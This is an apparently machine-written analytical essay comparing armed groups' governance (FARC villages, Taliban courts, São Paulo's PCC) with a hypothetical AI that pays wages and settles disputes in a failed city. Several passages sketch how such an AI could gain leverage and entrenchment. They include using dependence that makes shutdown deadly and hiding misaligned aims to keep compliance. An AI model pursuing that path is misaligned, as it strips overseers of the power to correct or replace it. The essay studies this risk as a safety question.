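# Could an AI that supplies vital services entrench itself as rebel and criminal governors do?

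## Armed governors, vital services and the question about AI

Many rebel groups and criminal organisations make rules for the civilians around them, punish people who break the rules, settle disputes, and sometimes run clinics or schools. Political scientists call this rebel governance when insurgents do it and criminal governance when gangs do. Here, "armed governor" means a group of either kind. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025), estimated that 74 million people live under the full control of armed groups and another 130 million in areas that such groups contest. *Criminal Governance in Latin America* (2025), which draws on nationally representative surveys in 18 countries, estimates that 77 to 101 million Latin Americans live where criminal groups keep order or reduce crime. Both figures indicate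 only roughly how many people armed groups govern, because a militia can control an area and mostly leave its inhabitants alone, and people surveyed about gangs may keep quiet out of fear.

An AI system could supply some of the same services. Suppose that a national government in a failed state no longer controls one of its cities or provides basic public services there. An AI system that a donor installed before the collapse still pays the wages of nurses and water engineers, sends aid transfers to households by phone, and decides small claims between traders. The payments are a vital service, meaning one whose loss for days or weeks endangers lives or livelihoods. The AI commands no soldiers, has no family ties in the city and runs in a data centre on another continent. It could be a utility, like a power company that still operates after the ministry that licensed it has gone, or it could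 be on its way to ruling the city as an armed governor would. No known AI governs a territory, so any answer has to be inferred from armed governors, unarmed providers in war zones, and AI services that so far do much less than govern.

### Rebels who replace the state and gangs that rule beside it

The usual definition of rebel governance, from the political scientists Ana Arjona, Nelson Kasfir and Zachariah Mampilly, covers everything insurgents do to regulate the social, political and economic life of non-combatants during a civil war. Florea and Malejacq (2024), in *The Supply and Demand of Rebel Governance*, report an emerging consensus that it has three parts: making rules, enforcing them, and providing public goods and services. They call governance extensive where rebels monopolise violence, judge disputes, tax regularly and run social services, and limited where rebels keep the territory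 secure, collect a tax and otherwise leave people alone. Most cases fall in between.

The same armed group can govern two nearby villages very differently. Arjona's *Rebelocracy* (2016) describes two villages in the Colombian Andes, less than two kilometres apart, in an area that the FARC guerrillas controlled for about twelve years. In the village she calls Librea, the FARC had the final say in every dispute, managed divorces and inheritances, and decided what shops could sell and when people had to be home. In Zama, the guerrillas told villagers not to talk to the army and set some other rules, which people obeyed because the guerrillas had weapons. But peasant leaders went on judging disputes and calling meetings, and the community held the FARC back whenever it tried to take over that work. Arjona calls the order in Librea rebelocracy and the order in Zama aliocracy, or rule by others.

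Arjona's explanation depends largely on local courts. Rebels who expect to stay in a place want rebelocracy, while those who think only of the short term bring disorder. If a community already has effective and legitimate ways of settling disputes, its members can credibly threaten to resist together, and rebels who want rebelocracy settle for less. People who have no such institutions, or don't trust the ones they have, cannot bargain. She reconstructed the wartime histories of 74 Colombian communities, partly to test this account. It is directly relevant to the city with the AI, because the courts that might have restrained a newcomer have often gone by the time a state fails. Some may remain, since Zama's judges were peasants and people like them can still be there after a city loses its government.

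Rebels mostly govern as part of an attempt to replace the state. Kasfir distinguishes them from gangs by their aim in holding territory, which is to take over the state, secede from it or reform it. They tend to build state institutions early. *Ruling Rebellions*, by Loyle, Braithwaite and colleagues, cites Mampilly's finding that a police force was one of the first priorities of the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka.

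Gangs seldom want to replace the state. Lessing (2020), in *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance*, describes their rule as embedded in a larger domain of state power. It flourishes in pockets where the state has little presence, though police can usually enter at will and residents may still pay taxes and vote. Some gangs even help the state provide services. In the Brazilian city of João Pessoa, Lessing found, a prison gang called Okaida conquered a violent neighbourhood and then forbade crimes against the state's social-service workers so that they would feel safe enough to resume their visits.

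Lessing defines criminal governance as a criminal organisation imposing rules or restrictions on behaviour. He uses this definition to exclude a gang whose only rule is "pay", and a gang that gives out public goods without imposing any rules, which would be closer to a philanthropist. The same test can be applied to some of what the AI does. If it pays wages from a list that a hospital board draws up, it imposes nothing on anyone and is a utility, however badly the nurses need the money. But if it decides for itself who belongs on the list, it makes rules that people have to live by, and is doing part of a governor's work. Its small-claims rulings are governance from the start, unless some human body writes the rules and can overturn the results.

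### What coercion, services and ideology each buy

In *Statebreakers to Statemakers*, Keister and Slantchev (2014) built a formal model of how rebels get civilians to follow their rules. Rebels in the model want quasi-voluntary compliance, meaning that civilians acquiesce to someone who is able to punish them. Compliance brings in food, fighters, shelter and intelligence. Rebels produce it with three tools, which are coercion (c), services (g) and the ideological content of the policies they enact. Keister and Slantchev measure ideological content by its distance x from what the median civilian prefers, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete divergence. They call this distance "extremism", so whether a policy is extreme depends on the local population. Sharia law is extreme if rebels impose it on Buddhist peasants and moderate if they bring it to observant Muslims.

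Rebels can use coercion to gain compliance by catching and punishing people who evade taxes, inform for the government or organise a rival movement, which also warns everyone else. Coercion takes personnel away from the war, and in the model a unit of it is assumed to cost more than a unit of services. Services such as courts, clinics, schools and help with farming win loyalty and make rule easier to bear, but they too need money and trusted staff. Coercion and services both add less compliance the more rebels already use them. Changing policy to please civilians requires no money, but rebels have an ideal policy of their own, and the further they move from it, the less they enjoy the power they gain.

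Coercion and services are complements in this model. When it is dangerous to back a rival, a clinic wins more obedience for whoever runs it, and people who have a clinic resent a little extra coercion less. One can still partly replace the other, at a rate that depends on x. Civilians are wary of gifts from rulers whose aims they dislike, so the further policy strays from their wishes, the more services it takes to make up for a given loss of force. One of the simplest formulas that Keister and Slantchev found to fit these assumptions, writing S for compliance, is

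S = c^x · (c + g)^(1 − x)

If policy matches civilian wishes exactly (x = 0), this reduces to S = c + g, and a unit of services adds as much compliance as a unit of force. At x = 1 it reduces to S = c, and services have no effect. At x = 0.5, compliance is the square root of c × (c + g), so one unit of coercion with eight units of services gives a compliance of 3. Rebels who halve the coercion need 17.5 units of services to stay at 3, and with a tenth of a unit of coercion they need almost 90. With no coercion, the product is zero, so there is no compliance however many services they provide.

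This result is probably the least reliable part of the model, though it looks very bad for an unarmed provider. Keister and Slantchev wrote the formula for rebels, who always have some force. Their general assumptions are only that coercion makes services more effective, not that services fail without it. They also assume how civilians react instead of deriving it, and they illustrate their results with selected cases. Even taken literally, the formula has one exception, at x = 0, where a provider with no force still gets compliance equal to its services. An AI whose rulings and payments followed residents' wishes exactly would be in that position. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, would have to keep those aims out of its policies or lose compliance.

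In the model, rebels who cared only about compliance would adopt civilians' preferred policies and coerce as little as possible. Rebels whose own goals lie far from those of civilians coerce more, provide fewer services and still end up with less compliance. Keister and Slantchev give the example of Che Guevara in Bolivia. He occasionally provided medical care, which had worked well for him in Cuba, but locals mostly refused to help him and eventually informed on his group, and he came to propose "planned terror". Rebels who get more money spend it on both coercion and services but don't change their policies. When the Abu Sayyaf Group in the Philippines collected large ransoms in the early 2000s, it got better weapons but otherwise carried on much as before.

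In Keister and Slantchev's model, relative prices matter more than wealth. When services become cheaper, rebels provide more of them, coerce less and move their policies towards what civilians want. When services become more expensive, for instance because a government has cut off humanitarian aid to rebel areas, rebels rule more harshly and adopt more extreme policies. Keister and Slantchev do not discuss AI, but their reasoning extends to it. If AI made judging claims and moving money much cheaper, an armed group that took over such a system could rule with less force and be obeyed more.

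### Dependence, leverage, authority and entrenchment

Compliance is a single quantity in the model, and it is too coarse for the question about AI. A nurse who cannot do without her wages, a nurse who changes her behaviour to keep them, and a nurse who accepts the paymaster's ruling on her neighbour's fence are in quite different situations. Four terms keep them apart:

- **Dependence** is the condition of users who would suffer serious loss without a provider and have no ready substitute.
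- **Leverage** is the ability to change what others do by threatening to withhold, limit or redirect a service.
- **Authority** is the position of a body whose rules people generally follow because they treat it as the one that decides.
- **Entrenchment** is authority that survives attempts by the population, or by those formally in charge, to end it.

In a hypothetical town with a single borehole, the pump runs on a timer and anyone can fill a bucket. The town depends on the pump, but nobody has leverage. Then one man gets the only key to the valve. He now has leverage and can make the baker give him free bread, but people resent him and still take their boundary disputes to the elders. Over several dry years, they start bringing disputes to him, at first about places in the queue and later about fences. He has authority once they follow his rulings even when no water is at stake. If the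 district then drilled another borehole and appointed another judge, and everyone switched to the new judge within a month, the first man was never entrenched. He would have been entrenched if people had ignored the new judge, or if the district had backed down because nobody else could run the pump.

Real cases don't have to follow these steps in order. In Zama, the peasant leaders had authority because their neighbours recognised it. The FARC, which had the rifles, got obedience on some matters but never became the body that decides.

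Gangs offer clearer examples of authority that lasts. Lessing, in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2022), observes that people in neighbourhoods where gangs operate usually answer clearly that the gang is in charge. After nearly 40 years of brutal state repression, the Comando Vermelho, a drug faction that grew out of Rio de Janeiro's prisons, controls more favela territory than any other armed group. In Medellín, the arrest of the city's top crime bosses between 2018 and 2020 had little effect on everyday governance by neighbourhood gangs. Lessing suggests that states tolerate this partly because they benefit from it. When a gang keeps order, police and prison wardens have an easier job, even if they take no bribes. This mechanism does not require an armed provider. Officials formally in charge of an AI might likewise put off replacing it because it spares them work they would struggle to do themselves.

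### Performance, procedure and identity

Rulers can control a population through fear, but governing is easier when people obey willingly. In *New Directions in Rebel Governance Research* (2021), Loyle, Cunningham and colleagues use "legitimacy" for the beliefs that lead people to obey willingly. People can hold those beliefs for different reasons.

A ruler has performance legitimacy when people accept it because it delivers results. Civilians are more likely to see rebel groups as legitimate if the groups keep their promises to provide social services and seem able to go on doing so. A ruler has procedural legitimacy when people accept it because they think it makes decisions fairly. Loyle and colleagues cite the *firdi baito*, local courts with considerable autonomy under the Tigray People's Liberation Front in Ethiopia, and the elections that the National Resistance Movement held in its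 village committee system in Uganda. Procedural legitimacy matters so much to anyone who judges disputes because a losing party can accept a verdict on procedural grounds even though it gets nothing from it.

A ruler has identity legitimacy when people accept it because they see it as one of their own or as standing for a shared faith, nation or cause. A similar idea plays a large part in Florea and Malejacq's explanation of why civilians ask for rebel rule. They argue that demand depends on how people view the state and on whether the rebels seem compatible with their own values, ideology, identity and preferred forms of political organisation. This overlaps with Keister and Slantchev's x, but x concerns the policies that rulers enact, while identity concerns who the rulers are. An AI could enact every policy that residents want without being their kin or sharing their faith.

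Services alone are weak evidence of any of this. Loyle and colleagues warn that not every rebel group seeks legitimacy, and that some govern to control the population or gather information. A full waiting room shows that people need a doctor, but we can only learn whether they would obey whoever pays the doctor by looking at what they do when obeying doesn't get them treated.

### The analogy and where it may fail

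There is good reason to compare an AI provider to an armed governor. People in a failed state still need to collect debts and receive wages, so they have reason to turn to whoever handles these things reliably. Some armed groups became judges because civilians pressed them to. Nepal's Maoists created courts in direct response to the state's failure to provide law and order, according to Loyle and colleagues, and the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland policed local crime under pressure from the nationalist community. If people grant authority to whoever does this work, an AI that did it could acquire authority too, whether or not anyone planned it.

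The question matters to AI safety researchers because dependence on an AI might make it hard to correct long before it had authority over anybody. The obvious remedy for a misaligned AI is to correct it or switch it off, but switching off a system that pays a city's nurses and feeds its poorest households could kill people.

Armed governors back their services with force and deliver them through people who live nearby, so it is hard to tell from their record how much the services achieved by themselves. This counts against the analogy with an AI. The main differences are that an AI would have no coercive force, no local personnel and no physical presence.

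The lack of force may be the most serious of these. Lessing holds that all criminal groups ultimately rely on guns and the willingness to use them, even those that lean on soft power and perceived legitimacy. An AI's nearest equivalent is exclusion, which means punishing someone by cutting off a service or freezing an account. *Ruling Rebellions* offers some precedent for ruling this way without violence. It notes that communities can deter violations by withdrawing a person's share of common benefits, but adds that such informal methods may need a political actor to back them up when they fail. Exclusion also works only on people who need the service, so a militia with its own cash and clinic would have little to fear from it.

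Even rebels with plenty of supporters can have trouble with staff. Several people close to the founder of Abu Sayyaf said he wanted to provide services, but his ideology was too unpopular to attract the technocrats who could have run them. This helped push the group towards coercion. Florea and Malejacq point out that rebels who do find staff have severe problems supervising them. An AI would need fewer clerks and perhaps no judges, but it would still need intermediaries, the local people or organisations that carry out a remote provider's decisions, to deliver medicine or evict a tenant who lost a case. Those intermediaries would have their own interests, and residents might come to see them as the ones who decide.

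Distance seems less of an obstacle to governing than it once did. Loyle and colleagues argue that rebels can govern without holding territory, by moving money and recruiting online, sending out mobile courts, or leading from abroad. Hasan di Tiro, the head of the Free Aceh Movement, ran a self-styled government in exile from Sweden for almost the whole of its war against Indonesia. But his movement also tried to govern inside Aceh, and the judges of Nepal's mobile courts travelled to the villages to hear cases. An AI that residents could reach only by phone would be more remote than either, and anyone able to shut down the city's network could cut it off from them.

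## How the Taliban turned courts into rule in Afghanistan

The Taliban, an Islamist movement, ruled most of Afghanistan from 1996 until a US-led invasion drove them out in 2001. They began to regroup in 2002 and 2003, and retook Kabul in August 2021. For most of the time in between, they ran courts even though the country had an internationally recognised government, a state judiciary and, at the peak, around 150,000 foreign troops. Judging disputes was the first service they offered civilians, so Afghanistan is a good case for examining whether a group that runs courts can come to govern.

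In *The Taliban Courts in Afghanistan*, the sociologist Adam Baczko (2024) treats law as a resource that the Taliban used against armies with far better weapons. *Life under the Taliban shadow government* (Jackson 2018) draws on interviews with 162 people in seven provinces, divided fairly evenly between Taliban members, government and aid workers, and civilians.

### From a few judges to a court system

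Nobody knows exactly when the Taliban's first judges appeared. Judges active in Helmand and Logar provinces in 2006 told Jackson it was around 2003 or 2004, but she could find no one who had served before 2006. She cites one estimate of 500 judges by 2010. By 2011 there were three levels of court: primary courts (usually one per district), provincial courts, and a supreme court across the border in Pakistan. Coverage was uneven. Kunduz province had a judge for every district and its own appeals court, while Logar had one provincial judge and a few others who travelled between districts.

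The Taliban also tried to discipline the judges. Most received training, usually in Pakistan, and some sat exams in Islamic law. An oversight commission sent members into Afghanistan to check on courts, though Jackson found that these checks were limited.

Jackson found no grand plan behind this. A former member of the Taliban leadership told her that the government was very corrupt, "so justice was the first need". He said that even people in government-held areas brought cases, because they wanted justice and not because they wanted the Taliban. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, traces the corruption to how the state was built after 2001. Governments relied on anti-Taliban warlords to keep order, who filled justice posts with their own followers.

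The National's *Afghans flock to Taliban courts seeking swift justice* reports that kidnappers held Shir Aga, a lorry driver, in a dry well for 13 days. He sold his lorry to pay the ransom, then reported the crime to the police and the intelligence service. After weeks without progress, he took the case to a Taliban court in rural Herat, which resolved it.

According to *Courting Civilians During Conflict* (Grasse, Sexton and Wright, 2024), Taliban courts typically heard serious personal and family disputes that neither the state nor customary mediators had managed to settle. State courts were too expensive or too far away, and village elders could not enforce a decision against someone determined to ignore it.

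### A land dispute, step by step

Suppose a farmer in a district with no resident judge believes his neighbour has ploughed across their boundary and taken a strip of his field. The example is invented, but it follows the procedure Jackson's interviewees described.

He starts by taking a letter to the Taliban's shadow district governor. If the district had a permanent court, he would go straight to the judge. Speed and low cost attract him at this point. People told Jackson about judges who arrived by motorbike within hours of such a letter and settled the dispute by the end of the day. This was probably faster than usual, because mobile judges had so many cases that governors sometimes settled disputes themselves to lighten the load. The courts were cheap because they were not corrupt, according to the Law Gazette's review of *The Taliban Courts in Afghanistan*.

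The governor then summons the neighbour by letter. A man who expected to lose could ignore a summons from village elders, but he is more likely to turn up for an armed movement, so the threat of force matters from this second step, even if nobody mentions it. The governor may deal with a small matter alone. Otherwise he calls the judge and tells both sides how long they will have to wait.

The judge tries mediation first. If that fails, each man gives a written account and produces witnesses, and village elders attend the hearing. The court relies mostly on local knowledge, since neighbours remember who farmed which strip. But Taliban courts, which were set up to compete with the state, also used the state's records. When the Taliban seized district centres and cities, they took land deeds, marriage records and files from prosecutors' offices, and they bribed or coerced officials into stealing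 particular records. Several judges told Jackson that they needed accurate accounts of who owned land and how earlier cases had ended.

Religious standing matters most when the judge rules. Judges said they relied on the Quran, accounts of what the Prophet said and did, and precedent, and people widely accepted the Islamic principles that the courts applied to land. But when judges talked through real cases, Jackson noticed that custom, common sense and political judgement also counted. A former judge from Logar said that a murder victim's family could insist on an execution, but he would urge them to forgive the killer because an execution would make the killer's family want revenge.

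According to George Washington University's summary for a talk, Baczko argues that due process, impartial judges and enforced verdicts made the Taliban's courts one of the few predictable institutions in people's daily lives. The Taliban rotated judges within districts, which brought justice to villages far from any courthouse and may also have made it harder for one family to befriend or bribe a judge.

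If the farmer wins, his neighbour may still be reluctant to give up the strip. Grasse and colleagues distinguish mediation, which works when both sides prefer to keep the agreement, from judging, which needs a third party to make the loser comply. They describe a village in Ghaziabad district where a quarrel between families over a forest had caused constant insecurity. Taliban judges settled it and relied almost entirely on a threat of arson to enforce the settlement.

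The neighbour could appeal to the provincial court and then to the supreme court. Few people did, because they feared what might happen if they challenged a Taliban judgment, and this made verdicts look more final than they were. The appeals Jackson heard about usually came from powerful families or businessmen. Where control of an area switched back and forth, people often took the same dispute to court again under whoever was in charge.

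The farmer now has a reason to want the Taliban to stay, whatever he thinks of them, because if the government returned, his neighbour could ask it to reverse the ruling. Grasse and colleagues call this a vested interest. People who were never in court can have one too, such as villagers who had been caught up in the forest quarrel. This vested interest is a form of dependence, and the courts created more of it each time they settled a dispute that nobody else could.

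### What surveys and interviews show

Grasse and colleagues tried to measure how Taliban courts affected public opinion in the early 2010s. They compared districts where the courts arrived with a weighted average of districts that never had one, choosing the weights so that the two had followed similar paths beforehand. After the courts arrived, willingness to take disputes to state courts fell by 15 percent and support for the Taliban's return to power rose by 23 percent.

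People answering questions about an armed group in wartime have good reason to lie, but Grasse and colleagues think it unlikely that lying alone explains the shift, and changes on the battlefield support their view. After Taliban courts arrived, the Taliban carried out more shootings and bombings, and more coalition soldiers were killed or wounded. Recruitment did not change. People who used government courts were more likely to tell the coalition about planted bombs, so the Taliban may have gained mostly because civilians stopped informing on them. However, the link between using government courts and informing is a correlation. People who already trusted the government may have been more willing both to use its courts and to talk to its allies.

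It is harder to say why opinion moved. Grasse and colleagues found fewer major disputes between civilians, which fits the idea of a vested interest, but they also found more insurgent intimidation of civilians. They argue that the courts made intimidation more effective. When rebels punish people more or less at random, people who have never informed are in as much danger as informers, and might as well help the government. Trials that an innocent person can expect to win make keeping quiet the safer choice, and let the rebels punish informers with less risk of a backlash. A fairer procedure can therefore help an armed group rule by fear, so the 23 percent does not measure how many people had come to think Taliban rule was just.

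According to Jackson's interviews, people were often grateful for how quickly the courts settled civil disputes, especially over land, though losers were less satisfied and many thought rulings arbitrary or extreme. They viewed spying cases far less favourably. These cases went to the military commission and the intelligence department, and the penalty could be death. In Kunduz, the Taliban broadcast confessions from mosques after Friday prayers.

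Even people who won a case in a Taliban court could lose control of what followed. In Helmand, a teenager called Abdul broke another boy's arm during rough play. The injured boy's parents went to the Taliban to get their medical bills paid, and the judge sent Abdul to jail. Airstrikes and raids often targeted Taliban jails, and the parents panicked about what would happen between the two families if he came to harm. They begged the judge to release him and ended up paying his fine, which was in effect owed to them.

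These interviews also have limits. Only a tenth of the people Jackson spoke to were women, and she found women living under Taliban control even harder to reach than Taliban members. She worked mainly in places where the Taliban had long been influential, and many people who disliked their rule and could afford to move had already left for the cities. She reported new information only when three apparently independent sources confirmed it, to guard against false or self-serving accounts. When she asked civilians whether they supported the Taliban or the government, most were confused or openly hostile. Many felt they had little choice and did whatever seemed most likely to keep them alive.

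Reports since 2021 still mention the courts' speed. According to The Diplomat's *Providing Rural Justice Aided Taliban's Takeover of Afghanistan* (2024), some citizens praise them for clearing huge backlogs, although they offer little due process and punish harshly. But now that the Taliban are the government, a dissatisfied litigant has fewer alternatives and more reason to be careful about complaining.

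### Whether rulings need territory behind them

Jackson argues that the Taliban began governing areas before capturing them, whereas scholars of civil war had long assumed that rebels must control territory first. In Kunduz City, which the government held, she saw Taliban letters on display in the bazaar, receipts for Taliban taxes, and university classrooms curtained to separate men from women. In many districts, government forces manned checkpoints until about four in the afternoon and then withdrew, and the Taliban took over until morning.

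Administrative documents from the war show that Taliban courts were available in 84 districts outside the Taliban's authority. Grasse and colleagues found that their results held up when they accounted for how much control the Taliban already had in each district.

The Taliban went on from judging disputes to making rules that nobody had asked for. They banned smartphones and cigarettes, told men how long to wear their hair, and stopped women going to the bazaar alone. They also supervised services that other people paid for. Taliban officials checked whether nurses had turned up at clinics run by aid agencies, and reported absences so that the agencies would dock the nurses' pay. Jackson heard that people came under this authority gradually, changing how they dressed and behaved before anyone forced them to.

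*Rebel rule of law*, a study based on dozens of interviews in western and north-western Afghanistan, found that the Taliban also used their courts to weaken and replace customary dispute resolution. A community that hands its disputes to an outsider loses some of the protection that Zama's peasant judges gave their village against the FARC. However, Jackson found that many Afghans, especially in cities, could still choose between Taliban courts, state courts and local elders.

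Three other insurgencies help explain when rebels can build institutions where a state's forces dominate. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought British rule from 1919 to 1921, the African National Congress (ANC) stepped up its campaign against apartheid from 1984, and the Armed Islamic Group (GIA) fought the Algerian state in the 1990s. All three meant to govern civilians, and none securely controlled much territory. Only the IRA and the ANC built institutions that lasted and that people used, judging by the three groups' records on local councils, schools, health care, courts and police.

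The difference may lie in how responsive the state was, meaning how far its decisions matched what the rebels' intended supporters wanted. A state can be capable without being responsive. Apartheid South Africa had a capable administration, but most black South Africans saw it as a source of oppression, and turnout in the 1983 elections for black local councils was below 20 percent. People who badly want an alternative are more willing to take risks to use one. Rebels can also win support while offering less, because the state offers so little, and residents help hide what the rebels build. Irish republican courts sat in barns and creameries, and one met inside a British-run court complex in Dublin, disguised as an ordinary legal consultation.

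In Algeria, the GIA announced a caliphate with eleven ministries in August 1994. The state was by then reforming local administration and settling more disputes itself, and there is no evidence that the GIA ever ran a school or a clinic. But the GIA also terrorised civilians, which would have put people off its institutions however the state behaved. The evidence from Ireland and South Africa has a similar weakness, because both rebel movements helped to cause the state failures they benefited from. The IRA attacked police barracks and its side threatened people who used British courts, while the ANC's campaign targeted councillors. Public anger at British and apartheid rule came first, though, so the rebels probably did not create all of the demand for their institutions.

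All of these groups had weapons, though none needed secure territory. The IRA used volunteers to enforce its courts' decisions. Grasse and colleagues report that rebels offered law or courts in slightly over half of the civil wars between 1945 and 2012. Because armed groups ran so many wartime courts, it is hard to find one whose rulings held without armed backing.

### What an unarmed judge could copy

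An AI judge with no fighters could still offer much of what brought Afghans to the Taliban. It wouldn't need weapons to rule quickly and charge low fees, and a judge reached by phone might be quicker than one who travels by motorbike. It could follow the same religious and customary rules. It would have no use for bribes, although the people who give it evidence might take them. Appeals could work better than the Taliban's, because a farmer who lost a case would have less to fear from appealing. The AI could also mediate wherever both sides would rather keep an agreement than go on fighting.

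Land records would be harder to get. The Taliban stole them or forced officials to hand them over, while an unarmed AI judge would need whoever held the registry to cooperate. It would also struggle to make an unwilling neighbour attend a hearing or leave the disputed strip. If the judge also controlled payments, it could collect some debts from the loser's account, but it would need intermediaries such as police or a militia to move anyone off a field. A farmer who won his case would then depend on them more than on the judge to keep his land.

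## How a prison gang governs São Paulo's outskirts from a distance

The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), or First Command of the Capital, is a gang that inmates founded in a São Paulo prison in 1993. Most of its top leaders live together in one prison, yet they set rules and settle disputes in poor districts on the edges of the city. Unlike a Taliban judge, who could ride out to a village on a motorbike, they cannot visit the places they govern, so they rely on messages and other people. The PCC is probably the closest human counterpart to an AI that rules from a distant data centre.

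The PCC's founders had survived a massacre in October 1992, when military police stormed the overcrowded Carandiru prison during a riot and killed 111 inmates, most of them defenceless. The gang promised to prevent another such massacre. By 2018 it had about 29,000 sworn members, and The Brazilian Report (2023), a news site, describes it as the most powerful criminal gang in South America.

Some of the best evidence on how the gang works comes from its own records. Lessing and Denyer Willis (2019), in *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance*, analysed hundreds of documents that police seized from two members in 2012.

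### From prison wings to the outskirts

Inside the prisons, the PCC killed its rivals and then imposed rules on everyone else. It banned theft, rape, crack use and unauthorised violence, gave food and medicine to the poorest inmates, and bargained with officials over family visits. The authorities moved its leaders from prison to prison to weaken them, but this helped the gang spread. In 2002 an internal coup brought in a leader known as Marcola, who replaced the founders' personal command with posts that members hold in rotation. The gang then began to use suspensions and expulsions in place of most of its brutal executions.

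PCC members took the rules home when they left prison. *Peace Dividends* (Pantaleão, 2025) dates the rules' spread through São Paulo's favelas, the city's poor informal settlements, mainly to the years from 2003 to 2006. According to *Pax Monopolista and Crime* (Biderman, De Mello and colleagues, 2018), the central rule was that nobody could kill without the PCC's permission, which usually came from prison. Some local gangs fought back, but many accepted the rule peacefully. The PCC did not occupy favelas with gunmen as Rio's Comando Vermelho did, and it let drug dealers compete as long as they didn't use guns. Residents uninvolved in crime also began to bring the PCC their everyday disputes.

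### Trials, credit and written records

For a serious accusation, the PCC holds a trial called a *debate*. A jury of imprisoned leaders hears the victim, the witnesses and sometimes a kind of defence counsel. Cases from the street almost certainly reach the jurors by mobile phone, and the PCC makes sure that inmates have phones. The jury needs strong evidence to convict, and an accuser who fails to prove a case can face punishment. This caution can allow the accused to escape. When one member faced the death penalty for an unauthorised killing, the PCC let him go to collect evidence for his defence, and he ran away.

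Lessing and Denyer Willis could study debts much more closely than trials. Almost all their documents came from the "Interior", a PCC unit that covers most of São Paulo state outside the capital and organises its branches by telephone area code. Police had arrested a bookkeeper and a disciplinarian, and a state official later gave Denyer Willis copies of their files without his asking. The more than 500 files included some music, apparently to fool investigators. To check that the documents were genuine, they compared the dates in the ledgers with those stored in the computer files, and found press reports or official records of many of the arrests. They then sorted every recorded punishment by type.

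Over about five months, the unit supplied drugs, mostly crack, on credit to some 500 dealers in 89 municipalities. It bought crack at 6,500 reais a kilo and sold it to dealers at 8,500, so it would lose money if more than 23.5 percent of the debt went unpaid. Lessing and Denyer Willis's estimates of non-payment range from 14 to 27 percent, and most are below that break-even point. So enough dealers paid to keep the business going, although they were scattered over a region so large that sending someone after each debtor could have been costly or impractical. No owner took the surplus. Apart from buying more drugs, the unit's biggest expense was the buses and vans that took prisoners' families to visit them, at about 85,000 reais a month.

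Dealers who fell behind on payments faced a fixed scale of penalties. The PCC first suspended a sworn member for 15 days, then expelled him if he still hadn't paid. A second suspension lasted 90 days, with 15 more to find the money, and a third offence meant automatic expulsion. In January 2012 the leadership announced that suspensions would start automatically once a debt was overdue, so the regional disciplinarian no longer had to meet each debtor in person. Of the 203 punishments in the documents, only one involved physical violence, an execution. In Rio, by contrast, the Comando Vermelho killed debtors in public the second time they failed to pay, according to the sociologist Michel Misse, whom Lessing and Denyer Willis quote.

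Even a two-week suspension goes on a man's record. The PCC keeps a file on each member and on the unsworn dealers who work with it, listing past punishments with the place, date and reason. An entry for an expulsion also lists the officials who judged the case, and bookkeepers could not record one until they had a summary from the central leadership. When a member arrives in a new prison or city, he has to report his record to the PCC's local representative. An imprisoned leader in another state told Lessing that he could have anyone's record checked. Lying about one's record is itself an offence, so most people tell the truth and checks are seldom necessary.

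Lessing and Denyer Willis compare a suspension to a low credit score. It does a dealer little direct harm, but it makes everyone he might work with wary of him, because the PCC has a reputation for punishing only the guilty. In one trial in a poor district of São Paulo, a man accused of embezzling from a drug business defended himself well, but an earlier 30-day suspension counted against him. He was convicted and sentenced to a beating. A relative said the conviction hurt him more than the beating, because it left him no way back into the world of crime.

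The documents cover about a year in one part of the organisation and contain almost nothing about its main drug markets in the capital. The PCC may punish people more harshly there. It could also have kept violent punishments in a separate file that police never found. Lessing and Denyer Willis think a separate file is unlikely, because the one recorded execution appears in an ordinary report on bad debts, where other killings of debtors would probably have appeared too.

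### Why a dealer pays a creditor in prison

A dealer has good reason to expect to go to prison one day, and the PCC runs most of the prisons where he might be sent. In 2016, São Paulo state held more than 237,000 inmates in badly overcrowded prisons with too few guards. In those conditions, inmates depend on the gang for protection and sometimes for basic supplies. A dealer who has paid his debts can count on the PCC's help when he arrives, while one who has cheated it will be locked up with its members.

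This form of leverage is not unique to the PCC. Skarbek's *Governance and Prison Gangs* (2011) describes how the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang in Los Angeles, could extort money from street dealers because they expected to end up in the county jails, where the gang had substantial control over inmates.

A typical dealer took half a kilo of crack on credit and owed 4,250 reais. Suppose he thinks he has a one in four chance of going to prison and ignores every other reason to pay. He will cheat only if being on good terms with the PCC in prison is worth less than 17,000 reais to him, since a quarter of 17,000 is 4,250. If police then arrest twice as many dealers and his chance rises to one in two, that threshold falls to 8,500 reais. The probabilities are invented, but Lessing and Denyer Willis make the same general argument, that when the state locks up more people, it gives the PCC more power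 over those still on the street.

Biderman and colleagues describe the arrangement as part insurance and part threat. Members pay a monthly fee while they are free. If they are arrested, they stop paying and the gang protects them in prison. Burglars and other criminals can buy the same protection without joining. Biderman and colleagues add that a rival gang would have to take over the prisons before it could replace the PCC, which is hard when the state guards them. The PCC's headquarters are therefore safer than a gang's stronghold in a favela, at the taxpayer's expense.

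The gang's power inside prison does less to explain why residents who never expect to go there obey it. They may fear the PCC members who live nearby, or they may think its rulings are fair. Researchers disagree even about why the members obey. The anthropologist Karina Biondi attributes the gang's authority entirely to shared norms, while others stress fear of punishment. Lessing and Denyer Willis say that their data cannot settle this. They note, however, that even inside prison, where the PCC could easily beat people, it mostly suspends or expels them. They take this as a sign that its leaders want what the first section called procedural legitimacy.

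But an organisation that can hurt people at any time may seldom need to. In May 2006, the PCC attacked police, buses and banks across São Paulo and set off riots in more than 90 prisons, bringing the city to a standstill for four days. The attacks ended only after officials had met Marcola. After that, anyone who received a polite notice of suspension knew how much violence the PCC was capable of.

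### Whether the PCC lowered the homicide rate

Homicides in the city of São Paulo fell from 5,979 in 2000 to 1,311 in 2007. Several researchers who worked in the favelas and prisons attribute much of the drop to the PCC, which would mean that a great many people obeyed a ban on killing that the gang issued from prison.

Biderman and colleagues tested this in 510 favelas between 2005 and 2009. They dated the PCC's arrival in each favela by the first call to an anonymous crime hotline that mentioned the gang there. They then compared changes in crime in favelas the PCC had entered with changes in those it had not yet reached, allowing for the possibility that more violent favelas were calming down anyway. Violent crime fell by about 11 percent after the PCC arrived. The fall was concentrated in the more violent favelas, and theft and robbery did not change, which suggests that the PCC was suppressing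 violence that was bad for its business rather than policing crime in general.

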